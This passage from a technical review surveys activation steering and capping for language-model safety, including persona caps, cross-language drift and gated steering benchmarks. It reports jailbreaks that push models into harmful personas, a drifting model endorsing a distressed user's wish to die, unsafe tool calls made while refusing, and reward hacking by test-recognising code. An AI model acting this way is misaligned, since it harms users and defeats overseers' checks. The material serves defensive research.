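Rewording the prompts used to build the vectors did not solve the problem. Seven types of prompt produced vectors that often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no type clearly outperformed the others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025) argues that a single straight direction is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

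A simple approximation shows what rescaling can do about this. If a push of one unit changes the score of prompt i by sᵢ, the full push changes it by about

a · σ · sᵢ

Re-estimating σ multiplies every prompt's change by the same positive factor, so it can correct a push that is too small or too large but can't reverse the sign of sᵢ. Suppose a push of one unit raises the score by 2 for two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 for the rest. The average gain is 1. Doubling the push doubles the average gain to 2, but it also doubles the harm to the last third, which an operator who tracks only the average would miss. Avoiding that harm requires a different direction for those prompts, or no steering.

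### One strength, chosen once

Freezing a strength can cause problems even when the new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Raj tested CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping accuracy losses on three general tests within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval had to stay within the budget. Raj then froze both the layer and the strength and repeated the measurements on new questions.

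The effects on behaviour carried over well to the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The accuracy limits were harder to meet. At the 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the frozen settings still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit on all three tests, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Chance probably accounts for many of the failures at the strictest limit, because one percentage point is 12 to 15 answers on tests of 1,172 to 1,500 questions. Some frozen settings also damaged abilities that the three tests didn't cover, and their effects carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free text.

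Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the inputs in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They compared CAA with three other methods for finding a steering vector, across eight behaviours. For each model and method, they picked the strength with the best control on held-out calibration data and kept it fixed in every later test. They added α·v at one layer without a σ, so the frozen number was α itself.

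The stress tests kept the question but changed its presentation. One added a system prompt that gave the model a role, and another relabelled the options from A and B to 1 and 2. A third encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into letters and digits. Others translated the question into Chinese or told the model to follow a conflicting rule. The table shows the average probability of the target answer for CAA on the refusal questions.

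| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, role prompt | Steered, relabelled options | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Role prompts and new labels did little harm on these questions and sometimes helped. On the hallucination questions, a role prompt lowered the score for Llama 2 7B from 0.78 to 0.67. Encoding the questions in Base64 brought the score close to 0.5 in almost every setting, about what guessing between two answers would give. Models of this size may fail to decode the question, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering strength.

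Ding and colleagues then applied three pass marks to CAA and a probe-based method on the refusal questions, which gave eight combinations of method and model:

- None passed on control, which required a target probability of at least 0.70 and a gain of at least 0.15 over the unsteered model, along with limits on accuracy and stability.
- Four passed on utility, which allowed a loss of at most 2 percentage points on general tests. All four used CAA. On Llama 2 7B, CAA raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, while the probe-based method lowered it by 11.
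- One passed on robustness, which required the steered model to keep at least 80% of its target probability under the worst stress test.

CAA on Gemma was the only robust combination, and it passed because its target probability started low. Under Base64, the probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of its starting value. Llama 2 7B ended slightly higher, at 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77. Subtracting the unsteered model's score under the same stress would show more directly how much control remained.

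Stronger steering might not have helped. With the probe-based method on Llama 2 13B, Base64 encoding lowered the target probability from 0.75 to 0.49, even though steering shifted the activations further on average (62.4 units, up from 54.7) and in a more consistent direction across questions.

Frozen statistics have also transferred well. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a probe to predict how far a model's probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question is from the ideal, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The system adds the predicted correction to the probabilities. It standardises each activation before the probe reads it, using frozen means and standard deviations from the training data.

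Miao and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 questions from two benchmarks and applied it unchanged to four others, on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 14% relative to the unsteered models, or about 7.6 percentage points. On Mistral, the accuracy gains ranged from less than one point on a mathematics test (44.9% to 45.7%) to almost 13 points on OpenBookQA, a science test (50.4% to 63.2%). Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell by 49%. The researchers suggest that one model's calibration improved less on one benchmark because that benchmark's answer options are much longer than those in the training data.

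CORAL's success is consistent with the FaithSteer-BENCH failures because the methods involved freeze different things. CORAL changes the answer probabilities and leaves the activations alone, so an oversized correction can't make later layers produce incoherent text. It also predicts a separate upward or downward correction for each answer, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts the activations in the same direction for every prompt. In addition, all of CORAL's test questions had the same multiple-choice format as its training questions, and none were disguised or encoded.

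Neither study tested re-estimated settings, so they show how well frozen settings held up but not whether recalibration would have done better. No published experiment appears to compare a frozen scale with a re-estimated one for the same steering vector on the same model under shifted traffic. Tan and colleagues came close by comparing vectors carried over from one prompt setting with vectors built in the new one. But rebuilding a CAA vector changes its direction as well as its length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

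### When the model changes

A steering strength in raw activation units rarely has the same effect in two models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from telling users what they want to hear, uses a coefficient range ten times larger for a Gemma model than for a Qwen model because Gemma's activation vectors have larger norms.

Steering each model by the same fraction of its activation norm is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. In *REACT*, Zhang and colleagues set the strength for two smaller models by matching the relative size of the steering used on the 8-billion-parameter model. They note that this calculation leaves out differences in how sensitive models are to steering. *Abstention is not Refusal* also expresses strength as a fraction of the norm, but the range still had to be lower for Gemma 3 than for its other models.

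Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied a safety intervention across small and larger models in the same family. The models can call software tools, for example to filter job applicants, and sometimes propose a harmful call even while refusing in words. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that tracks how often a request leads to such calls, then pushed the activations the opposite way.

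A linear map carries the direction from the small model to the large one. The map was fitted to predict the large model's activations from the small model's on 1,024 harmless prompts. The mapped direction is then scaled to length one, which removes any information about how large the push should be, so the large model needs its own σ and its own strength.

The paper's appendix gives the formula for σ. Let uᵢ be the position of activation i along the direction. Then

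σ = 1.4826 × median of |uᵢ − median(u)|

The factor 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation when the positions follow a bell curve. Because the formula uses medians, a few extreme activations hardly change σ. Bonás and colleagues measured σ for the smaller model on its activations from the harmful requests they had used to find the direction. They measured it again for the larger model, but on that model's activations from the harmless prompts, so a strength of 1 need not mean the same thing in both models.

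They chose the steering strength by trying six values from 0.25 to 8 on 17 separate scenarios. They rejected any value that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than 5 percentage points or caused too many malformed answers. From the remaining values, they chose the smallest whose benefit was within one standard error of the best. The table shows the results on 40 new scenarios.

| Model | Strength, in units of σ | Responses with unsafe tool calls, before → after | Change in accuracy on legitimate tool tasks |
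|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.25 | 20.6% → 14.6% | −0.4 points |
| Ministral 3 14B, mapped direction | 1 | 18.6% → 10.9% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 69.5% → 42.8% | −2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mapped direction | 4 | 48.4% → 13.0% | 0.0 points |

The researchers selected the same strength for both sizes of Llama. The larger Ministral model needed four times as many units of σ as the smaller one, even though the researchers had re-measured σ. Re-estimating σ alone would therefore have left the steering at a quarter of the strength they chose. They could not select a strength for the two Qwen models because neither made any relevant calls to reduce in the 340 responses set aside for selection.

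The size of the benefit is uncertain. For Llama 70B, the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 percentage points depending on which language model judged the responses, and no human checked the labels. In a separate test where tools ran in simulated environments, Llama 8B also took unsafe actions in fewer tasks, 41.5% instead of 59.5%.

In *PRISM*'s test across numerical precision, Bonás and colleagues labelled the requests using the behaviour of a compressed 4-bit copy of each small model, but they took the activations from the 16-bit original and steered that model. The resulting directions worked about as well as those from the original's own labels, reducing unsafe calls by 25.1 points compared with 26.5 on Llama 8B, and by 5.6 compared with 6.0 on Ministral 8B. The test does not show whether a σ measured at 16 bits suits a model that runs at 4 bits.

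The language results separate the effect of direction from that of scale more cleanly. The researchers built a direction from each of five languages and applied it to all five with the same σ and strength. On Llama 8B, a direction from the prompt's own language reduced unsafe calls by 44 points on average, compared with 20 for a direction from another language. The gap was wider for Hindi prompts, at 40 points compared with 5. The steering push was always the same length, so the smaller reductions came from the change in direction. A longer push might have recovered some of the difference, but the experiment didn't try one. On Ministral 8B, the language made almost no difference, with reductions of about 5 points either way.

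A vector can also lose part of its effect when a developer fine-tunes the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tests vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In five transfers between a base model and a version tuned for instructions or mathematics, the reused vectors gave 28% to 74% of the gain the receiving model got from its own vectors.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) covers steering that developers have written permanently into a model's weights. Later fine-tuning could bring back the original behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact, apparently because the model had learned to produce the behaviour in another way. If so, increasing the steering strength along the old direction may achieve little. Run-time steering has an advantage here because the operator can compute a new vector from the fine-tuned model.

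After any such change, an operator has to choose the strength again by experiment. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual choice as largely heuristic and proposes a two-step search. The operator first finds the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, such as when the model repeats the same few words whatever the prompt. The operator then picks the strength below that limit that has the most effect without exceeding a set loss of quality. For a safety intervention, this search needs harmful prompts to measure the effect and ordinary tasks to measure the loss. Re-estimating σ needs neither, so it takes little work, but it doesn't measure the effect on behaviour.

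## Caps on activations when conversations or languages change

An activation cap moves any activation beyond a set limit back to that limit and leaves the rest unchanged. Activations can cross the limit because the model has started to misbehave or because a user writes in Swahili. Recomputing the limit as a percentile of activations in new traffic does not distinguish between these causes.

### How the cap works

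In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activation capping to keep chat models in the helpful Assistant persona that developers train them to play. A prompt or a long conversation can draw a model into other personas, some of which will answer requests that the Assistant would refuse.

The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Responding as itself, it gave another 1,200 answers to the same questions. A second language model judged which answers fully played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers for each role. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the average activation of the answers the model gave as itself minus the average across the roles. The further an activation lies along this direction,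 the more the model is behaving like the Assistant.

The cap then changes each activation by this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, τ is the cap, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, the activation's position along the axis. Suppose τ is −0.67 and an activation's projection is −2. The difference ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −1.33, so the system adds 1.33 units of v, which raises the projection to −0.67. If the projection is 0.5, the difference is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The cap therefore keeps the projection from falling below τ, whereas replacing min with max would keep it from rising above τ.

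Lu and colleagues chose τ from the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the ordinary Assistant and some from the model in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. It was also close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers. Capping helped only when they applied it at several layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, so an operator has to store eight caps for Qwen and sixteen for Llama.

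The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without a cap, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the work. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

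### What a percentile does when traffic moves

Suppose the projections in the calibration data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 25th percentile is then −0.67. After launch, the whole curve moves down to a mean of −1.

| Traffic | Cap | Activations altered | Average projection after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in calibration | −0.67 | 25% | 0.15 |
| Mean falls to −1, cap frozen | −0.67 | 63% | −0.42 |
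| Mean falls to −1, cap recomputed | −1.67 | 25% | −0.85 |

The frozen cap alters far more activations and moves them further, by 0.93 units on average instead of 0.60, which cancels a little under half of the shift. With the recomputed cap, the average after capping falls by the full one-unit shift, from 0.15 to −0.85, and the system no longer alters the 38% of activations between the new cap and the old one.

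Recomputing the cap removes the correction if the shift in activations is the misbehaviour the cap exists to correct, but if the shift is harmless, freezing the cap distorts most of what the model computes at that layer for no benefit. The same ambiguity arises in image models that recompute their statistics on new pictures.

The 25% share of activations below the cap holds only for data like the calibration set, which Lu and colleagues deliberately filled with role-play. In ordinary traffic, that share could be higher or lower from the first day. Because the cap is near the Assistant's average, a small shift in ordinary answers can also move many activations across it.

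An operator who recomputes the percentile from live logs also has to record each projection before the cap is applied. After capping, no projection lies below τ, so repeated updates from the capped values could raise τ but never lower it. If several layers are capped, even the projections recorded before capping at later layers reflect the changes made at earlier ones. Running the model uncapped on a fixed set of prompts avoids both problems.

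### Conversations that drift away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues measured one real shift by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted on some tasks. Conversations resembling therapy and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved the models far towards the other end of the axis, without any jailbreak attempt.

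In one such conversation, a simulated user was in emotional distress, and Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

In a larger, more systematic experiment, the researchers combined 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening exchange lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Answers that started near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. Harm also depended on the persona. The model complied with more harmful requests as a "demon" than as an "angel", although the two lay about equally far from the Assistant.

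A cap will therefore also alter some harmless answers in therapy-like conversations. But Lu and colleagues designed it to limit the drift seen in such conversations, and the case for freezing it is strong. A cap recomputed on these conversations would fall along with their activations, and would stop correcting the model for users who may be especially vulnerable to a bad answer.

How far the cap falls depends on which conversations the operator pools. In the bell-curve example, suppose a tenth of traffic drifts down by one unit and the rest does not move. A single cap recomputed on all traffic moves from −0.67 to about −0.80 and alters 58% of activations in the drifting conversations, compared with 63% under the frozen cap. If the operator calibrates a separate cap for those conversations, it falls to −1.67 and alters 25%. Separate calibration by topic would thus weaken the cap most in the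 conversations that need it.

A conversation's topic does not reliably indicate whether a model has drifted. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures how models' behaviour changes over long coding-agent sessions, and reports drift across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably restore the original persona. The short coding conversations in the Assistant Axis experiments may therefore make coding look safer than it is over a long session.

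### Thirty-one languages

Changing the language also lowers projections, but in this case the model is answering ordinary questions. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in 31 languages on Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions. They compared each axis with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

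Similarities for the 30 other languages ranged from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish), with a mean of 0.743. Noise in the method accounts for little of this, since two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

The differences followed the amount of text available in each language. As a measure of that, Yoo and colleagues used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They found three correlations with this share:

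- 0.774 for the similarity of a language's axis to the English axis
- 0.904 for the length of the axis before scaling, which shows how far apart the Assistant and the other roles lie
- 0.831 for the position of the model's default state, its average activation when it answers as itself, along the English axis

Chinese was the main exception. It has a large share of the web, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one. Even so, its default state was closer to the English Assistant end than the default state of any other non-English language.

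The position of the default state matters most for the cap. Yoo and colleagues projected each language's default state onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53, where Lu and colleagues had capped this model, and subtracted the English cap. The questions were ordinary ones, such as how to maintain friendships. Averaged over those layers, English lay above the cap and all 30 other languages lay below it. A frozen English cap would therefore leave the average English answer unchanged but push the average answer in every other language towards the English Assistant, furthest in the languages with the least text.

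That is a prediction from geometry, because Yoo and colleagues measured positions and did not generate any answers with the cap switched on. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the push would make Swahili answers worse, safer or hardly different. They also used machine translations that no native speaker had checked. However, the link between web share and default position also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.862) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.657).

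### Are the lower positions harmless?

Some of the gap may come from differences in activation length rather than behaviour. At layer 32, the average length ranges from 123 units in Greek to 184 in Chinese, and the cap is a fixed position in those same units. A language with shorter activations can therefore have lower projections even when the model behaves in the same way.

But models are also less safe in many of these languages, so the low positions could reflect a real weakness. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The real gaps are probably smaller, because the African-language requests used cultural framings that the English ones lacked, and the scoring looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss many refusals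 in Yoruba.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction found in English carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They defined the direction as the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless English prompts, then measured how much of that difference appeared along the same direction in the other languages. Across Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, less than 10% remained in 11 of the 12 language-model pairs, and in several the sign was reversed. The exception was Swahili on Llama, which kept 27%. The refusal direction is not the Assistant Axis, and these were smaller models, but the result makes it risky to assume that a shift in activations between languages is only superficial.

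Yoo and colleagues have more direct evidence on their own axis. They jailbroke the model in several languages and measured how far the fully harmful answers lay from each language's default state. As a fraction of average activation length, the distance was 0.080 in languages with plenty of text and 0.057 in those with little. A smaller shift seems to be enough to make the model misbehave in languages with little text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the first group had only two languages, the second had three, and the margins of error overlapped.

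Both readings can be true. A low default position may do no harm when the user asks about friendships but leave less margin when the user attempts a jailbreak. The English cap could then protect Swahili speakers from harmful answers while making their ordinary answers worse.

Steering results support the first half of that possibility. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined a role-play jailbreak with harmful requests and steered activations towards the Assistant end. At the strongest setting, the rate of clear, useful help with the harmful request fell from 51% to 23%. This result doesn't carry over directly to caps, because steering shifts every activation by a set amount, while a cap would shift each one by a different amount.

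### One reviewed cap per language

Staff can calibrate a separate cap for each language, test it and then freeze it, which is a compromise between one frozen cap and a cap that keeps adjusting to all traffic. Yoo and colleagues suggest that caps may need separate calibration across languages. If all languages shared one cap, a language that makes up a small part of traffic would have little effect on where it was set.

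Each cap should be calibrated on a fixed set of prompts translated into the language, not on live conversations. The cap can then adjust to Swahili without also adjusting to therapy-like drift in conversations with Swahili speakers. Translating the original role-play prompts is a reasonable start, but a 25th percentile taken over all the answers would describe a different mix of personas in each language. In languages with plenty of text, 82% of the model's answers to role prompts played the role fully, compared with 38% in languages with little text.

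*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) places the limit in a way that depends less on the mixture. It uses a floor halfway between the tails of two groups of activations, one from wanted outputs and one from unwanted outputs. Collecting more examples of one kind alone does not move the midpoint much. The method also measures the cosine between the activation and the direction instead of the raw position, which removes the effect of shorter activations. However, it requires someone to identify unwanted outputs in every language.

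Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, show what choosing a cap by its effects on behaviour looks like when the domain changes. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. They capped a "hacking" direction in Qwen 3.5 27B from above. On coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, a lower ceiling left less room for hacking:

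| Ceiling | Runs with hacking | Normal tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 72% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the differences in tasks solved are within chance.

When Meek and colleagues moved from coding to 400 written tasks, the distribution of activations changed. They used 91 tasks to choose new caps and strengths, and tested on the other 309. Without intervention, the model hacked 42% of the time. A direction optimised on coding data, with a newly chosen cap, lowered this only to 34%. A direction trained towards refusals that suited the new tasks lowered it to 23%. A tighter cap on that second direction lowered it to 18%, but doubled the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 8%. Meek and colleagues report no test of the old caps on the new tasks, so the results don't show how much the new caps helped.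 The results suggest that a new cap on an old direction may recover only part of the effect.

The same could happen with languages. The Swahili and English axes have a cosine similarity of 0.378, so a drift of 10 units along the Swahili axis shows up as only 3.8 units along the English one. A cap that pushes the activation back by 3.8 units along the English axis then restores 1.4 units along the Swahili axis. The similarity comes from layer 32, though, and the gap between languages narrows at later layers, where the cap acts. In the steering tests, the language's own axis did only slightly better than the English one. When steering towards the Assistant, the difference was statistically clear at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. An operator could reasonably keep the English axis at first and recalibrate only the caps, which means 248 numbers for 31 languages and eight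 layers.

An operator who sets a separate cap for a language also assumes that the model's usual state in that language is acceptable. If the model is less safe in Swahili by default, a cap set near its usual Swahili state will keep it less safe. Before release, reviewers would need to test the model on harmful and ordinary Swahili prompts with no cap, the English cap and the Swahili cap, and have Swahili speakers judge the answers. If the English cap reduces harm and leaves ordinary answers intact, the operator has no reason to lower it, even if it alters many activations.

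Finally, the system has to select the cap for the right language. The model may not answer in the user's language. Yoo and colleagues had to translate their jailbreak text because, when the prompt opened in English, the model often answered in English whatever the language of the request. The positions they measured come from the model's answers, so the system would have to identify the answer's language as the model writes it, and the first few words provide little evidence. Some conversations also mix languages.

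If the system mistakes a drifting English conversation for one in a language whose cap is −1.67, it alters 25% of activations instead of 63%, and much of the drift goes uncorrected. The opposite mistake, treating an ordinary conversation in that language as English, alters 63% when 25% was intended. Using the English cap when the language is uncertain favours safety over the quality of answers, and the loss of quality would fall mostly on speakers of languages that the identifier recognises poorly.

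## Fixed rules that adjust to each input

A separate cap for each language requires sorting the inputs into groups first. A rule with frozen parameters can avoid this by calculating from each activation whether to steer and how strongly. Such rules differ mainly in the gate g in the formula h′ = h + g(h) · a · σ · v.

### One stored condition

Conditional activation steering (CAST), the method Lee and colleagues introduced, has an on-off gate:

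g(h) = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here c is the condition vector, proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. In some models, harmful prompts have lower similarity than harmless ones, so the comparison is reversed. The system checks the condition once, while it reads the prompt. If the condition is met, the system adds the refusal vector at every token of the answer.

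Besides the refusal vectors and their strength, CAST stores the condition vector c, the threshold θ, the layer where it checks the condition, and the direction of the comparison. A search over the training prompts picks the last three. The thresholds that worked differed by model, falling between 0 and 0.1 on Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmful prompts on Zephyr.

Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. With the refusal vector always on, it refused 98% of harmful prompts and 92% of harmless ones. Applying the vector only when the condition was met lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 15 points, to 83%, but cut refusals of harmless ones to 2%.

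### A learned strength for each token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) calculates its sliding scale as follows:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h), where g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·(h − m) + b))

T(h) is the activation after full steering, which can use any method. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fit the classifier g to a source set of unwanted text and a control set of neutral text. A third set of target examples shapes T but not the gate. For toxicity, each set held 32 sentences. Each layer stores the weights w, the mean activation m and the bias b, a total of 8,193 numbers for activations of length 4,096.

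On Qwen 2.5 7B, plain contrastive activation addition lowered the toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding the gate lowered it to 9.8%, compared with 11.1% for CAST. Each method used the steering strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity within 5% and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, within 3% of the unsteered model. The gate helps because it steers harmless tokens only slightly, so steering can be stronger on the other tokens within those limits.

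The frozen classifier worked fairly well on new text. On 600 held-out comments from its own dataset, its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. On a different dataset, in which people had marked the toxic words, it ranked marked tokens above unmarked ones in the same post with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76, so its ranking partly carried over. This second test did not measure whether the probabilities, which set the steering strength, were still accurate.

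When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added enough noise to swamp the training activations, the classifier's output settled around 0.5 and every input received about half the steering. But an unfamiliar input in real use can still score close to 0 or 1, even if its activation is far from all the training examples, because the classifier's output depends only on the activation's position along w.

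### A decision for each neuron

GAPS adds a finer selection to either of these gates. It multiplies each neuron's share of the push by two further switches:

h′ = h + a · g(h) · (m_sep · m_post(h) · v), calculated neuron by neuron

The switch m_sep never changes. It is 1 for neurons whose activations reliably separate the wanted concept from the unwanted one in the calibration data. With 700 examples of each concept, a neuron passes if its AUROC is above about 0.61 or below 0.39. The switch m_post depends on the current activation and is 1 when

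p(hᵢ | unwanted) > p(hᵢ | wanted)

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and both distributions are normal. The method stores two means and two variances per neuron, or 16,384 numbers for one layer of length 4,096, plus the fixed switches.

*GAPS* reports that DSAS alone lowered Gemma 3 4B's share of toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5%, and that adding the m_post and m_sep switches lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the further reduction came from m_post, which lowered the share to 1.3% without m_sep.

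The comparison in m_post assumes that both concepts are equally likely before the activation is observed. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 for wanted text and 1 for unwanted text, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. GAPS then steers the neuron whenever its activation exceeds 0.5, which includes 31% of its activations on wanted text. If activations on harmless traffic shift upward by 0.5, that share rises to 50%.

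Using the true odds would not necessarily help. If 1% of text is unwanted, Bayes' theorem moves the boundary from 0.5 to 5.1, which this neuron almost never reaches, so the switch would almost always stay off. Equal odds are more reasonable when a token-level gate runs first, because unwanted text should be more common among the tokens it selects. *GAPS* suggests a lower prior for mostly harmless traffic and a higher one under attack, but leaves the choice to future work.

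### Steering less on unfamiliar prompts

None of these gates checks whether an input resembles the calibration data at all. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, add such a check to a steering method they call COBRAS. Their "support gate" starts from a score for how isolated a prompt's activation x is:

u(x) = −log(φ(x) · ψ(x))

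The function φ is a weighted sum over the stored unwanted examples, in which nearer examples count for more, and ψ is the same for the wanted ones. A high u means that x has little support from the stored examples. The gate then ranks the prompt against a set of reference prompts. If r(x) is the share of reference prompts with a lower u,

g(x) = min(1, (1 − r(x)) / (1 − p))

With p set to 0.7, a prompt at the 70th percentile or below gets full steering, one at the 85th gets half, and a prompt more isolated than every reference prompt gets none. The system computes g at the prompt's last token and reuses it for the whole answer. It stores the example activations, their weights and the sorted reference scores.

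Dalili and colleagues built the steering and the reference set from TruthfulQA, then tested the steering on four other datasets: Natural Questions and TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MMLU (academic subjects). The table shows the average gate value and the score without and with gated steering, at p = 0.7. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative; the other scores are accuracies.

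| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: mean gate | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Mistral 7B: mean gate | Mistral 7B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 85.1% | 43.0% → 63.6% | 85.1% | 36.9% → 60.7% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 67.1% → 65.6% | 15.9% | 64.6% → 63.8% |
| TriviaQA | 30.5% | 87.0% → 86.8% | 25.1% | 85.9% → 85.6% |
| GSM8K | 7.3% | 48.7% → 49.5% | 0.0% | 36.2% → 36.3% |
| MMLU | 0.0% | 61.6% → 61.6% | under 0.1% | 58.1% → 58.1% |

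The 85% on TruthfulQA follows from the formula, which gives full steering to 70% of the reference prompts and half, on average, to the other 30%. An operator therefore loses about 15% of the steering strength even when traffic matches the calibration data exactly.

The gate still prevented large losses in accuracy. Without it, one COBRAS setting raised Llama's TruthfulQA score to 68.1% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 48.7% to 1.3% and MMLU accuracy from 61.6% to 48.5%. With the gate on and p set to 0.8, GSM8K accuracy was 48.6%, MMLU accuracy was 61.6%, and the TruthfulQA score was 64.8%.

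Some of the unfamiliarity came from formatting. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts included worked examples, while the other two datasets reused the TruthfulQA instruction. Users could therefore change how much steering they get by formatting the same question differently.

### The thresholds that remain

A rule that adapts to each input still depends on calibrated numbers, and small errors in them can matter. Dalili and colleagues also tried a simpler gate that halves the steering at a set distance from the stored unwanted examples, chosen as a percentile of the distances among those examples. Moving it from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%.

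The percentile was so sensitive because the stored examples were questions with answers, while the gate receives only prompts. A typical TruthfulQA prompt lay at the 96th percentile of the stored distances and a typical GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, so the useful range was about three percentiles wide. The support gate takes its reference scores from prompts and was less sensitive. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%.

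Input-dependent rules also make many mistakes on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For each model tested, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours of each prompt. Half of the neighbours kept the original's structure, and half reused its harmful words. *PatchBench* compared always-on steering with CAST and two other rules: AdaSteer, which scales the push by a harmfulness signal, and AlphaSteer, which learns a push designed to spare ordinary abilities.

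| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless neighbours refused | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU change | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmless neighbours refused | Gemma 3 4B: MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 2.9% | – | 18.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Always on | 88.4% | 52.2% | −6.2 points | 87.1% | 71.6% | −17.2 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 29.2% | −0.1 points | 58.5% | 23.2% | −0.5 points |
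| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 34.7% | −5.8 points | 87.6% | 13.3% | −4.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 26.2% | −2.5 points | 65.8% | 5.2% | −10.2 points |

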